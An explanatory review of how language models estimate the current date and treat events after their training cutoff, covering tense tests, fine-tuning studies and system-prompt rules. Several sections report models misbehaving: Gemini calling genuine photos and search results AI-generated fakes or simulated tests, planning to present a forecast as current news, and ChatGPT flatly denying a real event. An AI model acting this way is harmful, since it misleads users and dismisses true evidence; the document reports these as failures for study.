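| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | February and September 2023 |

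For GPT-5, all the dates nearly coincide. Llama-3.3-70B falls to chance on financial facts after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but it answers news questions fairly well until 2023. Both measurements can be right, because a model's effective cutoff varies by kind of fact. Hundreds of articles report a famous person's death, but few mention the yen's average value in a given month. The dates also depend on the thresholds used to choose them. When Qian and colleagues lowered theirs from a half to a third, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six, while the dates for GPT-5 barely changed.

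### Answering as of a past date

Telling a model to assume an earlier date changes how often it claims to know the outcome of what it is predicting much more than it changes its accuracy. GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 39% of its predictions when it was given no date and in 1% when it was given one, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of such claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose instead, from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy also hardly changed.

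To be fair, the instruction asks for this, since someone playing an economist on 31 May 2023 shouldn't claim to know June's inflation rate. But a person who already knows the figure can't unlearn it for the exercise, and apparently a model can't either.

A date in the prompt can make a model recall what it knows about that period. Jia gave models economic data for a month and asked them to predict the market. Adding only the date made the newer models more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When he labelled the data with a date five and a half years off, the pessimism depended on whether the false date fell in a crisis. All six 2026 models he tested behaved this way.

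The only sure way to make a model ignorant of later events is to train it on older text. Qian and colleagues tested eleven small models built this way, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. All of them performed close to chance for the periods both before and after their cutoffs, so they knew too little for a comparison of the two periods to work.

### The year in a verb

Models are no more consistent about the present year than about their cutoffs. In their tense test, van Adrichem and colleagues give a model prompts such as "In 1960 there" for each year in a range. For each prompt, they compare the total probability of the past forms "was" and "were" with that of the present and future forms "is", "are" and "will". The year implied by the model's tenses is the first for which the present and future forms are more likely.

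The test covered 13 models that had only been pre-trained. The implied year differed from the year their training data ended by 0.85 years on average. It was exactly right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, even though the result for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years too late.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this with the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which was off by 2.71 years on average for the same models. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which is meant to find the version of Wikipedia that a model matches best, not the last date in its training data. These dates can differ by years. RedPajama's training text ended in June 2023, but its best-matching Wikipedia is from June 2019, and the tenses change in 2021.

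To ask for the year directly, the researchers used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", and averaged the answers. After pre-training, the small model OLMo2-1B gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and assigned about 6% probability to whichever year it named. After training on sample dialogues, the first stage of post-training, it answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60%.

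To test what post-training contributed, the researchers repeated it with altered dialogues. In one version, they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more. The resulting model's answers were still consistent, but the year it gave was 2021. In other versions, they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, and the answer shifted by the same amount. When they added 200 years, the model's answer was 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to make the answers consistent, while the years in the dialogues determine which year the model gives.

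### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues used OLMo2-1B to test three ways a developer could make a model treat a later year as the present. They stated the year in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on dialogues with shifted years, and edited the weights directly. They tested the system prompt with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, and fine-tuning and weight editing with eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

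| Method | Year the model states | Year its tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, after training with such prompts | Correct for 94.6% of years | Correct for 1.7% of years |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Within three years of three targets |
| Editing weights to change the stated year | Exact for all eight | Between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing weights to change the tenses | 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

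Even the 1.7% is probably coincidence. It amounts to 6 of the 351 years, and the tenses always implied a year from 2019 to 2030, whatever year the prompt gave. A model told that it was 2223 would repeat that year and still write about 2040 in the future tense.

Fine-tuning shifted the year implied by verb tenses only over short distances. With a target of 2041 the tenses implied 2040, and with a target of 2058 they implied 2050. With a target of 1988 or 2223, the implied year went back to about 2020. Editing the weights worked well for either measure, but no single edit changed both.

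The 94.6% and 1.7% come from one model with a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers also tried the prompting method on other models and found no steady improvement with size. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year it was given, but its tenses matched that year in only 1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also always stated the year correctly, and its tenses matched in 53% of cases. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters stated the year correctly in only 30% of cases, and its tenses matched in 26%.

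The two measures also seem to depend on different processes in the model. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year in the prompt, that largely controls the verb's tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt with a past year into one with a future year, the verb usually changed to the past tense. They found nothing comparable for the direct question. When they switched off parts of the model one at a time, different parts affected the answers to "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

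### Was Obama president in December?

Some questions depend on the current date without mentioning it. If someone asks in March what happened in December, people assume the question is about the most recent December. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. It also answered that the Black population of Alabama was enslaved in June. It gave similar answers for other months, and versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini did the same in informal trials.

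GPT-4.1 seems to have read "in December" as "in some December". Its answers don't show that it took the year to be 2015, because no single year could explain what it said about both Obama and the mammoths. A Gemini model that showed its reasoning explicitly settled on "in some December" too, and considered whether the species had existed at that time of year.

At other times a model appears to guess the year from the wording. GPT-4.1 was almost certain that Nazis were ruling Germany "on the 7th of December", but gave only a 20% probability for the 12th. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the date probably suggested that year. A model can thus have the right date in its prompt and still fail to use it, because nothing in the question indicates that the present is relevant.

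### Belief or grammar?

If a model's tenses reflected its beliefs, the tense test would measure its credences, and the probability of the past tense after "In 2023 there" would be its credence that 2023 is over. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for 2022, 0.6 for 2023, 0.3 for 2024 and 0.1 for 2025. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives a credence of 0.3 that it is now 2023, 0.3 that it is 2024 and 0.2 that it is 2025. The remaining credence is 0.1 that it is 2022 or earlier and 0.1 that it is 2026 or later. The median of these credences is 2024, which is also the first year for which the past tense is less likely than not.

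But a model could produce the same probabilities by imitating its training text, without any belief about the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the data for OLMo2's two stages of pre-training. In these counts, the tense changed at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. In OLMo2-7B's probabilities, it changed at 2022 and then 2024.

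They also replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". A model that knew when the Games would take place and believed it was 2023 should have used the future tense. The OLMo2 models mostly used the past, even for events years after their training data ended. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since small models may not know the dates of the events, and sentences that begin this way are usually about the past.

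A model's choice of tense might also be unaffected by today's date because, before post-training, its only task is to continue a document, and the right tense for a document depends on when its author was writing. Even a model that knew it was 2030 should continue a 2023 newspaper article in the tenses of 2023. Since all the documents the model has seen are from before its cutoff, the tense test may be measuring when the model expects a text to have been written. That would explain why the test finds the cutoff so well and why a statement about today's date has so little effect. It would be a weaker explanation for a model that has been through post-training and whose prompt says that the year is 2041.

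Explaining the model's tense as grammar doesn't show that its direct answer is a belief. That answer followed whatever years the researchers put into the sample dialogues, so it could also be a learned phrase. The answers to factual questions imply yet another date. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models for the latest Olympic host, Nobel laureate and so on, the versions without post-training gave an out-of-date answer 81% of the time and a current one 4%.

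People can be inconsistent about the date too. In early January, many write the old year on forms although they would give the right year if asked. We say they believe it is the new year and write the old one out of habit, because they correct the mistake when they notice it and plan by the new year. Lewis and Perry both tied beliefs to what people do. On that approach, we can reasonably ascribe a single belief to someone if it explains most of their behaviour and the exceptions look like slips.

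By this standard, we can reasonably say that a model believes it is 2027 if it reads that date in its prompt, counts from it to work out someone's age, and corrects a wrong tense once a user points it out. If it states 2027 but calculates ages from 2024, no single year explains what it does. Reporting each year with the tasks that produced it would then be more accurate than looking for the one the model really believes.

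By the same standard, asking a model questions that depend on the current year is a better test than asking it for the year. A developer could ask how old someone born in March 1990 is, how many years remain until 2030, and whether a passport that expires in 2026 is still valid, first with a date in the prompt and then without one. The answers show which year the model uses in its calculations, and a mistake in them is more likely to harm a user than a wrong tense.

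## How models treat dates and events later than their cutoff

A wrong guess about the year does little harm if the model drops it as soon as it is given the right one. Some models have argued with the user instead, and others have answered correctly while reasoning that the date must be part of a test or a story. Both are forms of *date confusion*, which means treating a true later date, or true later events, as false, fictional or a test.

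### Karpathy and Gemini 3

The best-known case involves Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, he had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model's pre-training data went no further than 2024, and when Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025, it treated the claim as a trick. He offered press reports, pictures and Google search results as proof. The model replied that these were AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

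Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he switched it on, the model checked the headlines he had shown it, including ones about Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI. It found that they were real and apologised, writing, "My internal clock was wrong."

The headlines were the same both times, but it was reasonable for the model to trust the search more, because a user can paste in anything and the output of a search tool is much harder to fake. A bad prior could explain both the refusal and the sudden reversal, as in the earlier example where only a second, independent piece of evidence overcame a prior of one in a thousand.

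A bad prior doesn't explain the dead giveaways so easily. If the images were genuine, the model was finding signs of forgery that weren't there. A model that does this will become more confident in its mistake with every picture, because it treats evidence for the true date as evidence against that date. However, this is only one person's account of a single conversation.

### A clock that doesn't exist

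Google's previous model had the same problem. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user posted some of the model's reasoning. The model had attributed 2025 timestamps in a script's output to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user gave the correct date, 3 April 2025, it considered four explanations: a typo (which it rated most likely), a sincere mistake, a test of its knowledge, and the wrong clock again. It then replied that according to its "internal system clock" the date was 3 April 2024.

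The model has no such clock. It seems to have taken the day and month from the user's message and changed the year. Its list of explanations left out the true one, that its information was old, and evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation the model isn't considering. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version that other users in the thread mention, so April 2024 was too early even as a guess at when the training text ended.

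Mistakes like this can waste people's time. One user in the thread describes troubleshooting Microsoft's Active Directory while the model kept attributing the problem to a wrong system date. The user went looking for that fault before realising that the model had the wrong year.

### The present as a hypothetical

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post from February 2026, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro produced before answering questions with the help of search results. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it had reasoned that the news pages it found, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, suggested an "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2, which jefftk was using at work, as fictional.

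Another question was about the US vice president hosting an episode of a talk show from the White House. The model decided that its search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. It took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. But a stated date is evidence of a test only if tests state dates more often than ordinary conversations do, and companies routinely put the date into the prompts of their consumer apps. The model should have used the date to settle what year it was and left its estimate of the probability of a test roughly unchanged.

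According to jefftk, the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, though it spends a lot of time and text getting there. The habit is still risky. When jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model planned to write a forecast and present it as current news. This plan is harmless while the model copies its search results, but it also lets the model invent events when the results run out. In a forum post titled *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that a Gemini coding agent added reference links about a current war to a website. None of the links worked, and the agent then explained why it had thought that 2026 was in the future. That belief may not have caused the broken links, since models also invent links about the past.

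These cases involve three failures that need different remedies. In the first, a model assumes the wrong year when it has no evidence of the date, and a developer can prevent most of the harm by supplying the date. In the second, the model rejects good evidence as fake. This is harder to fix, because the model can also reject the date it is given. In the third, the model answers correctly but treats the present as fiction, so a test that checks only the answer will miss the failure.

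### Where Gemini's disbelief comes from

In an informal research update from June 2026, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind traced date confusion to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of post-training in which a model learns from sample prompts and answers. An earlier update, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had compared finished Gemini models with versions that had been through only pre-training and SFT. Both scored about the same on a range of safety tests, which made SFT the natural place to look for the cause.

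To measure date confusion, the team gave models 800 prompts asking them to summarise documents dated 2026. Another language model judged whether each response expressed doubt that it was 2026, and the score is the share of responses that did. The score counts doubts in the reasoning as well as in the answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that rejects a document from one that summarises it correctly while treating it as fiction.

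The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash, which has the habit, with Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the answers Olmo had learned from, written by two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

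The model still doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. The results with Kimi's and GLM's answers confirmed the pattern. The prompts and the pre-trained model were the same in every case, so the difference must come from the answers. The trained models were consistently less confused than the models that wrote the answers, so they picked up only part of the habit.

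Next, the team mixed the two sets at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. To find out which answers mattered, they picked out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and treated these separately from the rest:

| The 734 prompts with a date in an answer | The other 9,266 prompts | Does the trained model doubt the date? |
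|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as with all of Gemini's answers |

So 7% of the data is enough to cause the habit, and replacing the answers in those examples is enough to prevent it, though deleting the examples hardly helps. The team tried the same swaps with answers that refuse a request, answers that play a role, and the 2,327 answers that mentioned possibly being in a simulation. None of these swaps changed date confusion by more than the examples' share of the data would predict. This is some evidence against the idea that Gemini doubts the date because it has learned to suspect simulations in general.

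The results fairly clearly rule out pre-training and particular prompts as the cause of the habit. Changing the answers removed it, which wouldn't have happened if pre-training had fixed it in place, and Olmo's answers to the same prompts didn't produce it. The team also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same starting weights. That is unlikely here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

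Two explanations remain for why deletion fails. The other 9,266 answers may contain traces of the same doubt that are too faint for the filter to catch. Or the model may learn from all the answers together to imitate the sort of assistant that would write them, including that assistant's doubt about the date. Google DeepMind regards the smooth rise as mild evidence for something like the second explanation. The evidence seems very weak, because a random half of the Gemini answers contains about half of the date-related ones, so we would expect a smooth rise even if only those had an effect.

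Replacing the bad examples looks more promising for developers than deleting them. Without examples of how to respond to a later date, the model has to generalise from the rest of its data, whereas a few hundred examples of an assistant accepting the date would make it rely less on such generalising. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that the year stated by a much smaller model followed the years in its sample dialogues. The experiments don't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the behaviour. It may have learned it from the answers of earlier Gemini models, since Gemini 2.5 already showed it in April 2025.

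### Chatbots and breaking news

Journalists have found similar errors in public AI assistants. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him on 8 May. From late May to early June, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope when Finnish journalists asked, and Copilot and Gemini gave Dutch journalists the same answer.

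A fifth of the roughly 3,000 answers had major accuracy problems. This figure combines outdated information with invented details, so it doesn't show how many answers were simply old. A model that names Francis as Pope also doesn't necessarily have the wrong date. It may have the right date, June 2025, but not have checked whether the Pope has changed.

Within hours of US forces capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, *WIRED* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the claim, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that stories to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The lack of reports in information from late 2025 is not evidence against something that happened in January.

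*WIRED* attributed this to training cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had probably not searched the first time.

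Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots decide for each question whether to search, and companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told *WIRED* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on the answer. Date confusion could also be a cause. If the model itself decides whether to search and treats its cutoff as the present, it has no reason to look for anything newer.

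Failing to search can't be the whole explanation, though. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, published its own test on 5 January. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but described the reports as speculative and rejected the premise of the question. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the event.

In the first hours after an extraordinary report, it is sensible for a model to answer that it can't confirm the event, not that the event didn't happen. Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found rates ranging from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

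### When the new answer is in front of the model

Developers have good reason to make models resist some of what they read, since users and web pages can be wrong. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a model may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts facts about the real world, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. But a true report from 2026 can also contradict the training data of a model from 2025.

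*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested how models handle such conflicts. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, each with an old value and a new one. The facts included footballers' clubs, company results, drug labels and deaths. Every prompt stated the date. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search, then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical lists of ten search results. Models could open the listed pages or answer from the snippets, the short extracts shown under each result.

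In one example, the prompt gives the date as 8 August 2026, and the question is whether Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

Search usually helped. Luna judged 97.5% of claims correctly with its own search tool, compared with 55.7% without search. On direct questions with the fixed lists, the models gave the current value in 86–95% of the answers they attempted. But Luna opened no pages in 54% of cases when it used its own search. Across all the models using the fixed lists, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened.

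That comparison alone doesn't prove that reading the page prevents the error, because models may skip the page more often on some kinds of question than on others. In a more direct test, Walters and colleagues asked three models whether each of 50 athletes still played for his former club. The correct answer was always no. This table shows how often the models said yes:

| Model | No evidence | List of search results | Current Wikipedia page in the prompt |
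|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

For the first two models, having the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the error. Gemma opened no pages in its 14 failures with the search list. Qwen3 8B did worse with search than with no evidence. Without evidence, it probably rejected or declined most claims whether or not they were true, which is the right policy when all of them are false. The search list gave it reasons to accept claims, because the snippets for sports questions contained the old club about as often as the new one (70% and 72% of the time).

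To see why a model may give the old answer even when it has been given the page, the researchers examined the layers through which three models process text. They estimated how strongly each model supported each answer at each layer. When Qwen3 8B failed, the new club had more support than the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma 4, support for the old club rose first and stayed higher. Even in the failed cases, the page increased support for the new club, but it reduced support for the old one much less than in the successful cases.

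The prompts for this test also included the old club in a list of facts about the player, so the old answer may be strong partly because of the prompt and not only because of the model's memory. The measurements are also correlations, and nobody intervened in the layers to see whether the answer would change.

A model could produce these results without doubting the date or treating the news as fiction. It can accept that it is August 2026 and still name last year's club. Supplying the date won't fix that, but making the model open the page before answering might. Repeating the question after each page also helped somewhat. In a harder task, where models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the question corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts.

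### Searching for the wrong year

A model that assumes the wrong year can also search badly. Suppose it is 2026 and a model that assumes it is 2024 searches for "German chancellor 2024". It will find pages from 2024 that match its training data and so appear to confirm its answer. The published evidence that models do this is indirect. Tabbit, a third-party website, reproduces instructions that Google recommends for Gemini 3 Flash. They tell the model to follow the supplied date when writing search queries, and add, "Remember it is 2026 this year." Google probably would not recommend this if the model always did it without being told. An application that uses this reminder has to update the year in it, or the reminder will cause errors.

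A search sometimes needs to use a past date instead of today's. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied questions about Chinese law, where a case from 2010 has to follow the law in force at the time. In one of their examples, the 2009 and 2023 versions of the same article lead to opposite conclusions about probation. They found that search agents rarely limited their queries by date. The models they tested without search recited the 2021–2022 versions of the law, which were near their training cutoffs, more accurately than older or newer versions. Fan and colleagues then trained a small model on questions from many periods, and it consistently included dates in its searches.

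Developers may not notice such errors if their tests don't penalise old information. *DREAM* (2026) examines a common method of scoring research agents' reports. An agent wrote three reports on each of 20 topics, one with current information and the others with searches cut off at the start of 2025 and the start of 2024. For the topic of current papal leadership, that method's comprehensiveness score rose from 48 with current information to 54 with the 2025 cutoff and 56 with the 2024 cutoff. The score on the paper's own measure, which checks whether a report covers the key current facts, fell from 64 to 0 with both cutoffs.

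### Time passing between messages

An agent that knew the date when a conversation began can still act on old information later in it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool, for example to look up a share price. Each conversation ends with a user's question that the earlier result would answer if it still held. The researchers varied how much time had passed and asked people whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly. They kept the cases on which people largely agreed.

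The score averages two percentages: how often a model used the tool when people thought it should, and how often it didn't when people thought it shouldn't. A model that used the tool in 60% of the first cases and avoided it in 70% of the second would score 65%. A model that always used it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because a model can't respond to a delay it can't detect. But even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models used the tool more often both when people wanted it and when they didn't, so they became more cautious in general but not much better at judging which information was stale. They also checked more often in longer conversations, as if the number of messages measured elapsed time.

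The models could read the timestamps but mostly ignored them. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 but few of the others. Training on the human preferences worked much better, at least for the small open models the researchers tried it on.

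OpenAI's new setting that periodically reminds an agent of the time may therefore help less than hoped, unless the model has also learned when the time matters. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds the elapsed time into the model as a hidden number instead of as text in the prompt.

### Which models still do this

The available evidence suggests that models from several developers give outdated facts even after a search, while open disbelief in a stated date appears mostly in Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed this disbelief when the DeepMind team tested it in the first half of 2026, and the team says this sets Gemini apart from the models it was compared with.

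A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post was less sure of that after a quick test of Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The reader found that the Gemma models did doubt the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The comment gives no figures. DeepMind had not released its 800 prompts, so the reader must have used different ones, and the different wording could explain the disagreement.

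None of these tests includes the strongest models released since September 2026. The work on elapsed time used models from 2025 or earlier. Walters and colleagues tested more recent models, but to save money they chose Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. A larger model might open more pages. Luna may also accept false claims more often in ordinary use than it did in their tests. Most of their prompts asked for a fixed final line with a verdict, and in a separate check without search, that requirement alone reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

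## Qualifying answers that may be out of date

*Temporal hedging* means qualifying an answer because the facts may have changed since the training cutoff. An answer needs more hedging when the fact is more likely to have changed or a mistake would do more harm. Even a model that accepts today's date can hedge too little, presenting old facts as current, or too much, adding so many warnings that useful facts are hard to find.

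### When a warning is worth giving

A warning does some good if it leads a user to check an outdated answer. It also has costs, because everyone has to read it and some people will check answers that were fine. Let *q* be the probability that the fact has changed, *L* the loss from acting on the old answer, *k* the cost of checking, *h* the share of users who check when warned, and *c* the cost of reading the warning. On average, the warning is worth giving if

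*h* × (*q* × *L* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose half of users check when warned, checking takes a minute, and reading the warning takes six seconds. If someone would waste half an hour writing to the wrong minister, the warning is worth including once the chance of a change exceeds 4%. If the mistake would waste five hours, the threshold drops to 0.4%, and if it would waste five minutes, the threshold rises to 24%. So the same answer may need a warning in one conversation and not in another. A model can rarely determine how much time a mistake would waste, but it can usually distinguish someone drafting a legal notice from someone settling a bet.

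Giving the date of the information takes far fewer words than a full warning. "In June 2026 the minister was X" is only a few words longer than the undated version, and it lets users apply what they know, which may include today's date and the result of last month's election. A model can therefore date almost any changeable fact and keep explicit warnings for cases that pass the test above.

The answer should normally include a best estimate too, since a user who hears only that things may have changed has nothing to start from. The exception is when a wrong estimate could do serious harm. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the system prompt for one of its older models, has such a rule for children's over-the-counter medicines. If the model can't find the product's label through a search, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist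 or a doctor.

Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are out of date. If it puts the same disclaimer on all 100, the user has to check every one to find the 10. If it never warns, all 10 go undetected. If it refuses to answer anything that might have changed, it may withhold dozens of correct answers to avoid 10 wrong ones. But if it warns about 20 answers, including 8 of the outdated ones, the user can find those 8 by checking 20 answers.

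### Four questions

Take a model whose training text ends in June 2026. It can't search the web, and its prompt gives the date as 1 December 2026 for the first three questions.

A model asked at what temperature water boils should say 100 °C at sea level, and it would be silly to mention its training cutoff. Any qualification should be about altitude, since water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres.

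Suppose a user asks who the finance minister is. At the yearly replacement rate of 20% used earlier for officeholders, the minister named in the training data has a probability of e^(−0.2 × 5/12), or 92%, of still being in post five months later. The 8% chance of a change justifies a warning for someone writing to the minister, but not for someone settling a bet. A good answer to the letter writer would be "It was so-and-so in June 2026 and probably still is, but check before you send anything." If the country was due to hold an election in October, the model should mention that instead of relying on the average rate.

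If a user asks what the newest AI model is, the answer a language model learned in training is almost certainly wrong. Between mid-April and early November 2026, Anthropic replaced its best public model three times, or about once every ten weeks. At that rate, the chance that its best model from June is still its best on 1 December is about 11%, and other companies release models too. The language model should name the newest model it knows of, give its date, and add that there is almost certainly a newer one. Saying only that the information "may be outdated" would understate how likely that is.

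Information in the prompt helps only while someone keeps it current. On 30 October, the Opus 4.7 prompt listed Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models. By 9 November, Anthropic had changed this to Fable 5.2. A developer who had copied the October list into another product would have given users an outdated answer within ten days.

Suppose a user asks "What year is it?" and this time the prompt contains no date. The worked estimate for a June 2026 cutoff gave 75% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 8% to 2026, so a good answer is: "Probably 2027. I don't have a clock here, and my training data ends in June 2026." Answering "2026" would be overconfident, and answering "I can't know" would withhold a guess that has a 75% chance of being right. If the user asks how many years remain until 2030, the model can answer "three, if it's 2027". If the user then gives the actual date, the model should use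 that instead.

### The informed person from the cutoff month

Anthropic has published its instructions on this subject since 2024. The sentence about a highly informed person in the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts already appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3*, dated 12 July 2024. In that version, the person is from August 2023, Haiku 3's cutoff month.

This is a good instruction because people already know how such a person would behave. For example, an economist who has spent the months since June 2026 at an Antarctic station without news still knows how long she has been away. On her first phone call home, she can name the finance minister as of June, expects prices to have risen a little, and doesn't accuse the person she called of lying when he mentions a resignation. Without the instruction, a developer would need many separate rules to cover this behavior.

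The comparison fits less well in other ways. The economist knows when she left, whereas the model needs its developer to give it both dates. Her knowledge also ends at the same moment for every subject, while a model's knowledge thins out over the last months before its cutoff and may end years earlier for some kinds of fact than for others.

Anthropic kept the original instruction and added others to it:

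| Prompt | Model | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Haiku 3 | Answer as an informed person from the cutoff month would |
| September 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Never call reported post-cutoff events rumours; just state the cutoff |
| October 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Discuss such events without confirming or denying them; don't speculate about current events |
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Neither agree with nor deny post-cutoff claims; name the last known officeholder and add that this may have changed |
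| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Point the user to web search for newer information |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Admit to not knowing, instead of guessing, when there is no real basis for an answer |

The September 2024 version stopped the model from dismissing news but only told it to mention its cutoff. The October version let it discuss an event as the user described it, which is more useful. If a user says that a minister has resigned, the model can explain how the country chooses a successor without deciding whether the resignation happened. The February 2025 prompt for Sonnet 3.7 did not include the rule against confirming or denying, but the rule was back by May.

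The May 2025 prompt also included the facts that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election and taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events fell before the model's stated cutoff, the end of January 2025. Anthropic presumably included them because the training data contained too little about them for the model to be reliable. Its prompt for Haiku 3.5 addressed the same problem by having the model answer questions about events just before its cutoff but mention that its information might be limited.

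Anthropic has also tried to keep the warnings short. It limited caveats to a single sentence per response in one version of the Haiku 3.5 prompt, and it asks for brief ones in the Fable 5.1 prompt. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it also tells the model to mention its cutoff only when relevant, but to tell the user wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". Almost any fact about the world could be, so a model that took the second instruction literally would put a disclaimer on nearly everything. The first instruction prevents this only if the model judges relevance well, and neither mentions how likely a change is or how much harm a mistake would do.

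### Neither confirming nor denying

The Fable 5.1 prompt tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search. This rule would have prevented some of the worst errors described earlier, such as ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The rule makes sense because a model's lack of memory of a post-cutoff event is no evidence that the event didn't happen. It also guards against the opposite mistake of agreeing with whatever the user says.

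But the rule treats all such claims alike. In the earlier example, a user's report raised the probability of a minister's resignation to 51% but that of a war between Canada and the United States to only 0.02%. A model that replies to both with "I can't confirm or deny that" fails to tell the user that the war is very unlikely.

Staying neutral could cost the user a lot of money when the claim is part of a fraud. Suppose a user has a letter saying that since August the tax office accepts payment only in gift cards. The model can't verify what the tax office did in August, but it should still tell the user that the letter is almost certainly a scam.

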